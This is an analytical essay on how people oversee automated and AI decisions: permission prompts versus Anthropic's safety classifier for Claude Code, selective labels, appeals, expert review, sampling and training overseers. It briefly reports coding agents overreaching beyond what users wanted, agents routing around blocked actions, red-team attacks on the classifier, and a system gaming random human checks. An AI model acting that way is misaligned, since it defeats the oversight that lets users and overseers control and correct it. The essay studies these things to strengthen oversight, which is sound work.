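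The August post also reports a controlled test, which is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a dedicated test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

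The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other two numbers below follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may well reflect fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

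The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, it published the study in the announcement that the classifier would become the default, and it credits the new mode with about 25% more proposed code changes among business customers who adopted it. The vendor recorded the testers' replies, but Anthropic commissioned the work and chose what to publish. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be explained by a convenient choice of testers. The exact figures are less certain, particularly for people working on their own projects.

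The test has no false-alarm rates, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. If we guess that the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, like ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8, not far from Team B's.

Anthropic gives both rates for the classifier in the earlier post, though for an earlier version and different data. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

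The same classifier shows how a criterion works in practice. Its first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and by itself it stopped 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. A second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider whatever the first has stopped. It removes most of the false alarms but lets through some more of the overreaching actions, so the criterion becomes more lenient. d′ also rises, from about 2.9 to 3.6, which means the extra reasoning helps the classifier tell the two kinds of action apart.

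### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

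Anthropic interprets this as learned judgement. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, offers some indirect support. Users whom an AI model rated as experts at their task prompted about 12 actions per instruction, compared with about five for novices. Hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or above, compared with 15% of novice sessions. So the users who delegated more also got better results. However, the ratings measure knowledge of the task, not practice with the agent. They also come from the same transcripts as the success scores, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent.

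The other reading is that users are becoming habituated. They may switch off the prompts because they are tired of them, then interrupt more because they have no other way left to stop the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, but this proves little by itself because most turns may be fine. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Interruptions often reflect impatience or a change of plan, so a rise from 5% to 9% needn't mean that users catch more errors.

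Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so someone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

To separate the two readings, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and judge both the turns they interrupted and the turns they left alone. Suppose 50 of an experienced user's 1,000 turns go wrong, and she interrupts 90 times. Her interruption rate in Anthropic's chart would be 9% however many of those interruptions stopped a wrong turn. If 35 did, her hit rate is 70% and her d′ is about 2.1. If only eight did, her hit rate is 16% and her d′ is about 0.4.

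Comparing each user's early and late sessions, on tasks of similar difficulty, would show whether d′ rises or falls. It would also help to know where users turn off the prompts. A user with good judgement would turn them off for a throwaway experiment but keep them on for a system that customers depend on, while a user acting from habit would turn them off for both. If users still slowed down for unusual commands after a thousand ordinary ones, that would suggest they were still reading them. Both explanations, good judgement and habit, may well be true of the same person, who has learned to spot a bad design but stopped reading the commands.

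### Should a classifier replace routine approval?

The case for replacing approval prompts with a classifier rests on how people behave when a program repeatedly asks them the same question. In the test with 1,053 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and the testers would have blocked six more. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Without a classifier, these users' commands would often run with no check at all.

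False alarms cause little disruption here too. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session the program returns to manual approval. A company can also improve a classifier for everyone at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked this classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

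Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, an AI model did the grading. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

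Fewer prompts would also leave people more time for the decisions they do engage with. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code puts forward for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Plans arrive less often, are written in ordinary language and concern things users have opinions about. This is consistent with Anthropic's June analysis, which found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. But a rejection rate measures oversight no better than an approval rate does. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have just thought of something else they want. The 39% rate shows that people read plans and respond to them, but not whether they catch the dangerous ones.

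Reviewing plans also can't replace checks on single actions, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still take a step that nobody authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Only the user knows what she meant to allow. Some of the 52 overreaching actions in the earlier test were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do sometimes stop what a classifier might let through.

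A flaw in a classifier also affects everyone who uses it until someone repairs it, whereas people tend to be careless at different moments. The low human score may be due more to the prompts than to the people. The same testers might have a much better hit rate if the interface asked a tenth as often and explained what each command would change. Anthropic compared the classifier with people who had to answer a stream of prompts, so the result is little evidence of how a careful reviewer would do with a few important actions to consider.

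Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In the earlier post it called the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That division seems right. For routine commands, the evidence favours the classifier over a person who has been approving requests for an hour. A person should still decide when one mistake could destroy something irreplaceable, provided she gets few enough of these requests to read them.

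If a classifier handled the routine approvals, the log would keep the classifier's blocks and the few cases it passed to a person, but lose most of the users' ordinary approvals and refusals. Trainers can do without the approvals if users were approving without reading. The refusals are a bigger loss, because when programmers refused an action, they typed what the agent should have done instead.

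## How can a reviewer tell whether a recorded intervention was right?

A programmer who refuses a coding agent's command believes the agent has made a mistake, but the programmer may have misread a harmless command. The log records the refusal either way. To find out which of them was wrong, a reviewer needs a reference judgement from a source other than the programmer or the agent.

Such disagreements can be frequent. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money before being released (cash bail) or only sign a bond. A risk-assessment tool recommends one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the judge saw the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation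 30% of the time. The tool was harsher in 195 of these cases and the judge in 89. We can't tell from these counts who was mistaken. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right either, since the judge and the tool can overlook the same fact.

Some of these questions are much easier to settle than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, whose answers people can in principle know, from prognostic tasks, which concern the future. A senior caseworker can read the dates on the cleaner's payslip to see whether it covered one week or four, so that task is diagnostic. Predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan is prognostic. Even an excellent loan officer will approve some people who later default, so one default doesn't show that the approval was a bad decision.

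### Outcomes that an intervention prevents

For prognostic tasks, the obvious reference judgement is what happened later, but an intervention can prevent that outcome from being observed. If a loan officer overrides the software's approval, the applicant gets no money, so nobody will know whether she would have paid it back. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this difficulty. In machine learning, a label is the known answer to a case, and here the decision under review determines which cases get one.

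| Software | Officer | What the lender sees later |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Repayment or default |
| Refuse | Approve (override) | Repayment or default |
| Approve | Refuse (override) | Nothing |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem at a company that made very small loans, which D'Amour advised as a graduate student. He could check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient. Likewise, a reviewer can use outcomes to check overrides that let something happen, but not those that stop something, and stopping things is a large part of an overseer's job.

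Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test. If a doctor dismisses a warning and orders no test, the record may never show that the warning was right.

A lender might estimate the missing outcome from the results of similar borrowers who did get loans. But the officer may have refused because the applicant gave evasive answers, which the form doesn't record, so borrowers who look similar on paper may not be comparable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data yield only a range of possible answers unless the analyst adds assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that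 people whom every officer would refuse never appear among the cases with known outcomes, so the lender has no similar borrowers to compare them with.

A stopped agent action is sometimes easier to judge. If a programmer stops an agent from deleting a folder, a reviewer with a snapshot of the files can delete the folder in a copy and see whether the program still works. She can't test a blocked email to a customer this way, because its effect depends on how the customer would have reacted.

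### What randomness can recover

A lender can find out whether a set of decisions improved as a whole, even without the missing outcomes. Suppose it shows its officers the software's advice on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and hides the advice on another 1,000.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 600 | 620 |
| Repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Defaulted | 60 | 50 |

Officers make a mistake when they approve someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid. Let *G* be the number of applicants in each group who would repay if they got a loan. Nobody knows *G*, but because the lender assigned applications at random, it should be about the same in both groups. The number of mistakes is then

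advice hidden: 60 + (*G* − 540) = *G* − 480

advice shown: 50 + (*G* − 570) = *G* − 520.

So the advice prevented about 40 mistakes per 1,000 applications, whatever *G* is. The Dane County trial was based on the same idea, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The calculation above treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a lender can give them different weights. D'Amour notes that a default mainly hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant.

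Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose one officer approves 90 of every 100 applications and a stricter colleague approves 70, and applications are assigned to them at random. The lender knows which of the lenient officer's 90 borrowers defaulted. It can remove the 20 that the software rates riskiest, then compare defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the strict officer's 70. If the strict officer's borrowers default less often, she is better than the software at picking whom to refuse.

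*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) builds on this approach and on related work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). It studies bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States who could override an algorithm, and compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a reviewer could not have distinguished them by override rate.

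These results depend on extrapolating from released defendants to detained ones, and on the assumption that the judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law required. Even if both are sound, the method can only be used to evaluate a judge's decisions as a whole. A trainer can use it to find out whose overrides are worth studying, but not whether a particular override was right.

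### Appeals and complaints

In public administration, an appeal makes somebody reopen the file and decide the case again. But claimants appeal against refusals and very rarely against grants they should not have received. Suppose overseers missed 30 wrongful refusals and ten wrongful grants in a month. If a third of the wrongly refused claimants appealed, the office would learn of ten of the 40 errors, all of them refusals. A trainer who relied on appeals alone would think that the software errs only by being too strict.

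Claimants who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, because appealing takes time, some confidence with official letters, and often advice. The EDPS warns that people may not know a machine was involved in the decision, and wants organisations to explain decisions well enough for people to challenge them. Without such explanations, the faults that are hardest for claimants to see, such as a misread pay period, will probably lead to the fewest appeals.

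A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. If the cleaner had won because she sent in a document that was not in the original file, the refusal might have been correct on the evidence the overseer had. The reviewer should record whether the appeal corrected a mistake or brought in new facts. Complaints are even weaker evidence, because a claimant may complain about a justified delay, while someone who has been overpaid has good reason not to complain.

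### Expert panels and hindsight

A panel of experts can judge any case, even a refused loan, whose repayment outcome is never observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using consistent agreement among experts as a substitute for the missing outcome. In the simulations of a follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), models that combined expert agreement with observed outcomes performed best in every scenario except the method's known failure mode. This work aimed to train algorithms, but the same idea can be used to train overseers. However, experts who learned from the same outdated guideline may agree on a wrong answer.

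Panels often meet because something has gone wrong, so they usually know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. A panel that knows a family lost its home sees a gap in the family's rent payments as an obvious warning. The overseer saw that gap among 500 files, many of which may have had similar but harmless gaps.

A panel can judge whether the output was wrong or whether the overseer should have intervened. It should judge the output using everything learned since, including the outcome, but judge the overseer's decision using only what she could see at the time. In the benefits office, where checking an output more closely is worthwhile only if the chance of an everyday error is above 5%, an overseer who has good grounds for estimating that chance at 2% is right to let the output pass. One in fifty such outputs will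 still be wrong, and a panel that judges by results will blame her for it. The same panel might count a check as a false alarm if she finds nothing in a file with a one-in-1,000 chance of a €40,000 failure, even though the check was worth its cost.

To judge the overseer fairly, the panel needs the file as it stood when the overseer made the decision, without the outcome. These files should be mixed with similar ones that ended well, because reviewers who see only cases that ended badly can guess the outcome. The members should write down how likely they think an error is before they learn the outcome. An office can measure its panel's hindsight bias by telling a random half of the members the outcome and comparing their answers with the other half's.

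### A second reviewer

Many organisations can't convene a panel for everyday decisions but can ask a second person to review them. The EDPS describes two ways to do this. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both people judge the case without knowing the other's decision. The EDPS considers the sequential form good for accountability and for decisions that leave time to reflect, while the parallel form encourages independent thinking.

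The parallel form is better for a reference judgement, because someone who reads "approved" at the top of a file may look for reasons to agree. The second reviewer should not see the machine's output either, at least at first. Otherwise automation bias can lead both people to the same mistake.

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 16% of errors. But if the pay period appears on neither reviewer's screen, they will both miss every error that depends on it. The second reviewer therefore needs to see the original documents.

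### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

Accidents occasionally provide comparisons that nobody could have set up on purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict how likely it is that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will call about the child again. It shows a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

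The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool had sometimes shown staff wrong scores, though most of these were only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores on the workers' screens. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because the workers had no choice about those.

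For displayed scores from 11 to 15, the workers treated some cases with the same score differently, which they would not have done if they had blindly followed the tool.

| Recalculated score | Calls sent for investigation | Investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than displayed | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Equal to or lower than displayed | About 30% | 15% |

The workers were also somewhat less likely to follow a mistaken flag. They sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but still sent 57% of those flagged by mistake. Outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high.

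The workers did take the tool into account. Of the cases whose recalculated score would have triggered a flag, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

The recalculated score is the number the tool would have shown if it had worked properly. It is still a prediction, and it can be wrong about a particular child. The figures for services are closer to a real outcome, but they exist only for families that the county investigated. Nobody knows what happened in the other families' homes, which is the selective labels problem again.

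It is also unclear whether the workers noticed that the scores were wrong. They could still look up the family's history in the county's data system, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The faulty zeros probably affected families with something in their records to count, and a worker could have found that information herself. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of discussions among child-welfare caseworkers to show that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If the hotline staff did the same, they may have reached better decisions without detecting any errors. In that case, a trainer should teach new staff to read the family's history for themselves rather than to recognise suspicious scores.

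Even so, this is some of the best field evidence available. As De-Arteaga and colleagues say, it would be unethical to show workers wrong scores about real children for an experiment. The fault changed what the machine displayed but not the calls or the families' histories. They also mention a study from Maryland, where human errors led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

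This comparison is possible only if the log has kept the scores that people saw. The researchers could not reproduce the Allegheny fault afterwards, so they could not have made the comparison without the stored scores. An organisation that finds a bug in its own software should save the affected records before repairing anything, then recalculate the outputs and check what its overseers did. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such faults are fairly common and rarely disclosed.

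### Checking what overseers let through

Appeals and accidents reveal some of the errors that overseers missed. To estimate how many there were in total, an office has to take a random sample of the decisions it accepted and review them again. Team A, from the earlier example, accepted 9,700 decisions in a month, and 40 of them were wrong. A random 500 will contain on average

500 × 40 ÷ 9,700 ≈ 2.1

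of these errors. The chance that it contains none is roughly (1 − 500 ÷ 9,700)⁴⁰, or 12%, which is about one sample in eight. A manager who drew such a sample might congratulate a team that had missed 40 errors.

Each error in the sample stands for about 19 in the whole month. The team caught 60 errors, so the estimated hit rate is 76% if the sample contains one error, 61% if it contains two and 44% if it contains four. All of these results are quite likely in an ordinary month. If the office does this for a year, it will have reviewed 6,000 decisions and found about 25 errors, and its estimate will usually be between 52% and 71%, compared with a true hit rate of 60%.

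This assumes that the second reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of the correct decisions as errors, they will report five false alarms in a sample of 500, alongside two real errors. Someone therefore has to recheck every apparent error before it goes into the statistics or a training course.

The EDPS accepts sampling where an organisation makes too many decisions to review them all, but warns that sampling normally happens after the decisions have taken effect. By then they may already have caused harm. Sampling does not protect people whose cases are left out, and it may miss a fault that affects a small group. If 2% of claimants are paid every four weeks, a sample of 500 will contain only about ten of them.

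The EDPS therefore asks organisations to make samples representative enough to reveal differences between groups, and to be open about how they choose them. It also wants more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Checking some kinds of case more often can save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,700 accepted decisions involve unusual payslips, and these contain 25 of the 40 errors. A sample of 250 unusual cases and 250 ordinary ones will contain between six and seven errors on average, compared with two in a random sample of 500. To estimate the total, the office has to count each unusual case in the sample as four and each ordinary case as about 35, or it will greatly overstate the number of errors. It should also keep sampling ordinary cases, because they might reveal a fault it doesn't know about. The software was 96% confident when it refused the cleaner,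 so a check of only low-confidence outputs would have missed her.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

An office can also choose cases at random before the system acts. In the "human in the counterfactual loop", a proposal from AI safety research, the system consults a person in a small random share of the cases where it would need a person's opinion, perhaps 0.001%. In the rest, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction.

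Because people answer so few questions, they can spend a long time on each one. The system still needs them, because it learns from their real answers and because people who are never consulted may forget how to do the job. The coin also has to be unpredictable. If the system could predict when it would have to ask, it could learn to predict human answers well only in those cases.

Because neither the overseer nor the machine chooses which cases get a careful human verdict, the answers would give a reviewer good reference judgements, as random re-review does. The reviewer would learn little from them about how overseers behave during ordinary work with a full queue, since the people consulted would have far more time.

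The right rate depends on the number of decisions. At 0.001%, the benefits office with its 10,000 decisions a month would consult somebody about once every ten months. At 5%, it would do so 500 times a month, the same number as in the sample above. A system that makes a billion small decisions could use the lower rate.

The proposal also takes human judgement as its standard. If the people consulted don't know that some payslips cover four weeks, the system will correctly predict their mistake and repeat it. An organisation should also mark the predicted answers as machine-generated in the log, so that a trainer doesn't mistake them for human decisions.

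### When the experts disagree

Two competent reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same file. Sometimes one of them has missed a document, and they will agree once she has read it. Sometimes they interpret a rule differently. The office should then decide which interpretation it wants and note the date, because earlier decisions may have followed the other one in good faith. Reviewers can also agree on the facts and the rules but weigh them differently, for example when judging whether a hesitant answer on the phone is a sign of danger.

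Offices often settle such cases by majority vote and store only the winning answer, which discards how close the vote was. Suppose five experts judge each case independently, each is right 80% of the time, and half the outputs they review are wrong. A unanimous verdict will then be right about 99.9% of the time, but a three-to-two verdict only 80% of the time. The record would show "should have intervened" for both. Real experts are not fully independent, so a unanimous verdict is less reliable than this calculation suggests, but it still deserves more trust than a close one.

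When several experts review a case, the record should contain each expert's verdict and reasons, written before they discuss it. When the office calculates hit rates, it can report the cases where the experts disagreed separately, so that an overseer doesn't get a bad score for siding with two experts out of five. For decisions with no objective right answer, such as whether a remark is offensive, the EDPS wants overseers to have criteria for what counts as a good decision. The experts' written reasons on both sides are a good starting point for those criteria.

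A trainer can also use a case on which experts disagreed, as long as she tells learners about the disagreement. Learners should hear what each side noticed and which further fact would have changed their minds. If she teaches the majority's answer as the correct one, learners may become too certain about similar cases.

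## How are recorded cases chosen and taught?

After a year of appeals and second reviews, the benefits office may have a few hundred cases with verdicts it trusts. A new overseer can work through perhaps twenty in a morning, so the trainer has to pick twenty that will help her with the thousands of files she will see later. The selection should include correct decisions as well as the worst mistakes, because she also needs to learn when she can leave the software's decisions unchecked. Each unnecessary check costs the office €20.

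### A model of the learner

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, treat the choice of cases as a mathematical problem. In their simple model, an overseer decides for each case whether to accept the software's answer or work out her own. They call her rule for deciding this her mental model of the system. They assume that training changes only this rule, not her skill at the task.

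Before training, the rule is just a habit, which they call the prior. She might, for example, rely on the software whenever she thinks her own chance of a mistake is above some level. Each teaching example then adds a lesson, either "rely" or "decide yourself", which she applies to similar cases. If *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) measures how similar a new case *z* is to example *zᵢ*, the lesson from that example applies when

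*K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) > *γᵢ*.

The lower the threshold *γᵢ*, the more cases the overseer applies the lesson to. If several lessons apply, she takes a weighted vote in which more similar examples count for more. If none applies, she falls back on her habit. Machine-learning researchers call this a nearest-neighbour rule. Mozannar and his co-authors chose it because psychological research suggests that people often decide by recalling similar experiences.

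To choose the examples, the trainer needs past cases with known answers. The right lesson for a case is "rely" if the software's expected error is no larger than the overseer's, and "decide yourself" otherwise. A program tries every case as an example, with every possible threshold, and counts the mistakes that the modelled overseer would make on the whole collection. It keeps the example and threshold that leave the fewest mistakes, then adds the next best example in the same way until the course is full. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it picks the best next example without planning further ahead. In the strictest version, all the cases near an example must have the same right lesson.

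### Six claims worked by hand

Suppose the office has six claims, A to F, with known answers. The software misreads four-weekly pay, so it is wrong on the first three. The overseer's own judgment is right on every claim except E, where she adds two incomes incorrectly. She trusts the software when the claimant has one job, because such claims look simple, and decides for herself when the claimant has two.

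| Claim | Pay period | Jobs | Payslip | Software | Overseer alone | Her habit | Right lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four-weekly | One | Photo | Wrong | Right | Rely | Decide yourself |
| B | Four-weekly | One | PDF | Wrong | Right | Rely | Decide yourself |
| C | Four-weekly | Two | Photo | Wrong | Right | Decide herself | Decide yourself |
| D | Monthly | Two | Photo | Right | Right | Decide herself | Rely |
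| E | Monthly | Two | PDF | Right | Wrong | Decide herself | Rely |
| F | Monthly | One | PDF | Right | Right | Rely | Rely |

Without training she gets A, B and E wrong. We can measure how similar two claims are by counting how many of the three features (pay period, jobs and payslip format) they share. If a lesson applies to claims that share at least two features with the example, the six possible first examples have these effects.

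| First example | Claims it applies to | Lesson | Mistakes left | Same lesson right for all of them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | Decide yourself | 1 (E) | Yes |
| B | A, B, F | Decide yourself | 1 (E) | No |
| C | A, C, D | Decide yourself | 2 (B, E) | No |
| D | C, D, E | Rely | 3 (A, B, C) | No |
| E | D, E, F | Rely | 2 (A, B) | Yes |
| F | B, E, F | Rely | 2 (A, B) | No |

A stricter threshold, under which a lesson applies only to its own example, leaves at least two mistakes. A looser threshold, under which claims need to share only one feature, always groups claims that need different lessons. So the program picks A. The only mistake left is then E, and adding E as the second example removes it. The trainer would teach A and E and skip the other four.

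Suppose a seventh claim has four-weekly pay, two jobs and a PDF payslip. It shares two features with E but only one with A, so the model predicts that the overseer will rely on the software, which will misread the pay period again. A larger collection would probably have contained such a claim. The method adds explanations to the examples because the overseer would also have avoided the mistake if she had learned the reason behind A, the four-weekly pay, and not just what A looks like.

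With thousands of claims, nobody could check every combination of examples. If each lesson is right for all the cases it applies to, the greedy method achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best set of the same size. This guarantee holds only for overseers who learn exactly as the model assumes, so the method needs to be tested with real people.

### The 2021 trial

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each question about a Wikipedia passage, participants could write their own answer or press a button to use a simulated AI's answer. The AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others.

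One group of 50 worked through nine examples chosen by the greedy method. Another 50 had examples chosen with LIME, a tool that highlights the words behind a model's answer. The remaining 50 had no lessons but, unlike the two taught groups, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

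| | Greedy examples | LIME examples | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Participant's own answers | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Answers taken from the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Overall, people taught with the greedy examples did not clearly do better than people who had no lessons. The taught group was better at recognising when to answer for themselves, but they also used the AI more often when it was wrong. The untaught group could see the AI's answer and reject it if it was bad, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons. It does suggest that nine examples help about as much as seeing the AI's output, which most overseers can do anyway.

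Half of the group with greedy examples wrote down the correct lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The lessons may not explain the whole gap, because people who work out which topics an AI is bad at may also read the passages more carefully.

The trial was also easier than real oversight because the researchers simulated an AI with tidier errors, having found that a leading real model's errors on this task came in only a few small clusters. But it was harder in another way, because they chose the examples without any information about the participants' habits or abilities. Their simulations suggest that this information matters. With full information and 30 examples, a simulated learner's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable. The gap was 6.9 points without information about the learner's habit, 13.5 without information about where the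 learner makes mistakes, and 16.7 with no teaching.

This is another reason for the benefits office to record some judgements before overseers see the output. The trainer can use those judgements to see where the overseers themselves go wrong.

Another simulation, in which learners sorted small pictures, suggests that choosing examples well matters most when time is short. Four well-chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random ones raised it to 95.3%. A trainer with a whole day could probably do almost as well with random examples, provided faults are as common as they were in the simulation.

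### Rules in plain language

Half the participants had failed to find the right lesson, so the next version of the method supplied it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first collect data on how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. A program converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then searches for groups of neighbouring cases, called regions, where people's habits lead to the most avoidable errors. A region must not be too small or too large, and most of its cases should call for the same action.

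A language model then describes each region. It gets 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a first description. The program finds the case outside the region that fits the description best and the case inside that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In the benefits office, the first description might be "payslips from cleaning companies". The program would find a cleaner with monthly pay whose claim the software handled correctly, and a shop worker with four-weekly pay whose claim it got wrong. The revised description might be "payslips that cover four weeks".

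The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with help from an image-recognition model. Each of the four experimental groups had 50 participants. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model. Some participants also saw live advice on whether to use the AI's answer.

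| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with live advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, live advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons, but had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was far better than the people at them, and because its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already showed people when to be careful.

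Even the traffic-light result doesn't show that the method picks better cases than a simpler one. Another group had lessons on regions chosen by an older method, with feedback but no descriptions, and got 80.4% right. The two groups differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that some practice with feedback helps than that these particular regions or descriptions help.

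### Which patterns are worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on exam questions. One possibility was that the model's errors followed no pattern that anyone could teach. To check, they used two measures:

coverage = wrong outputs in the group ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group ÷ right outputs in the group.

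A pattern with low coverage is hardly worth a trainee's time, and one with a low error ratio makes her suspicious of many correct outputs. Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 100 are wrong, and 25 of those errors are among the 200 decisions that involve four-weekly payslips. The pattern's coverage is 25 of the 100 errors, or 25%, and its error ratio is 25 wrong decisions to 175 correct ones, or 0.14.

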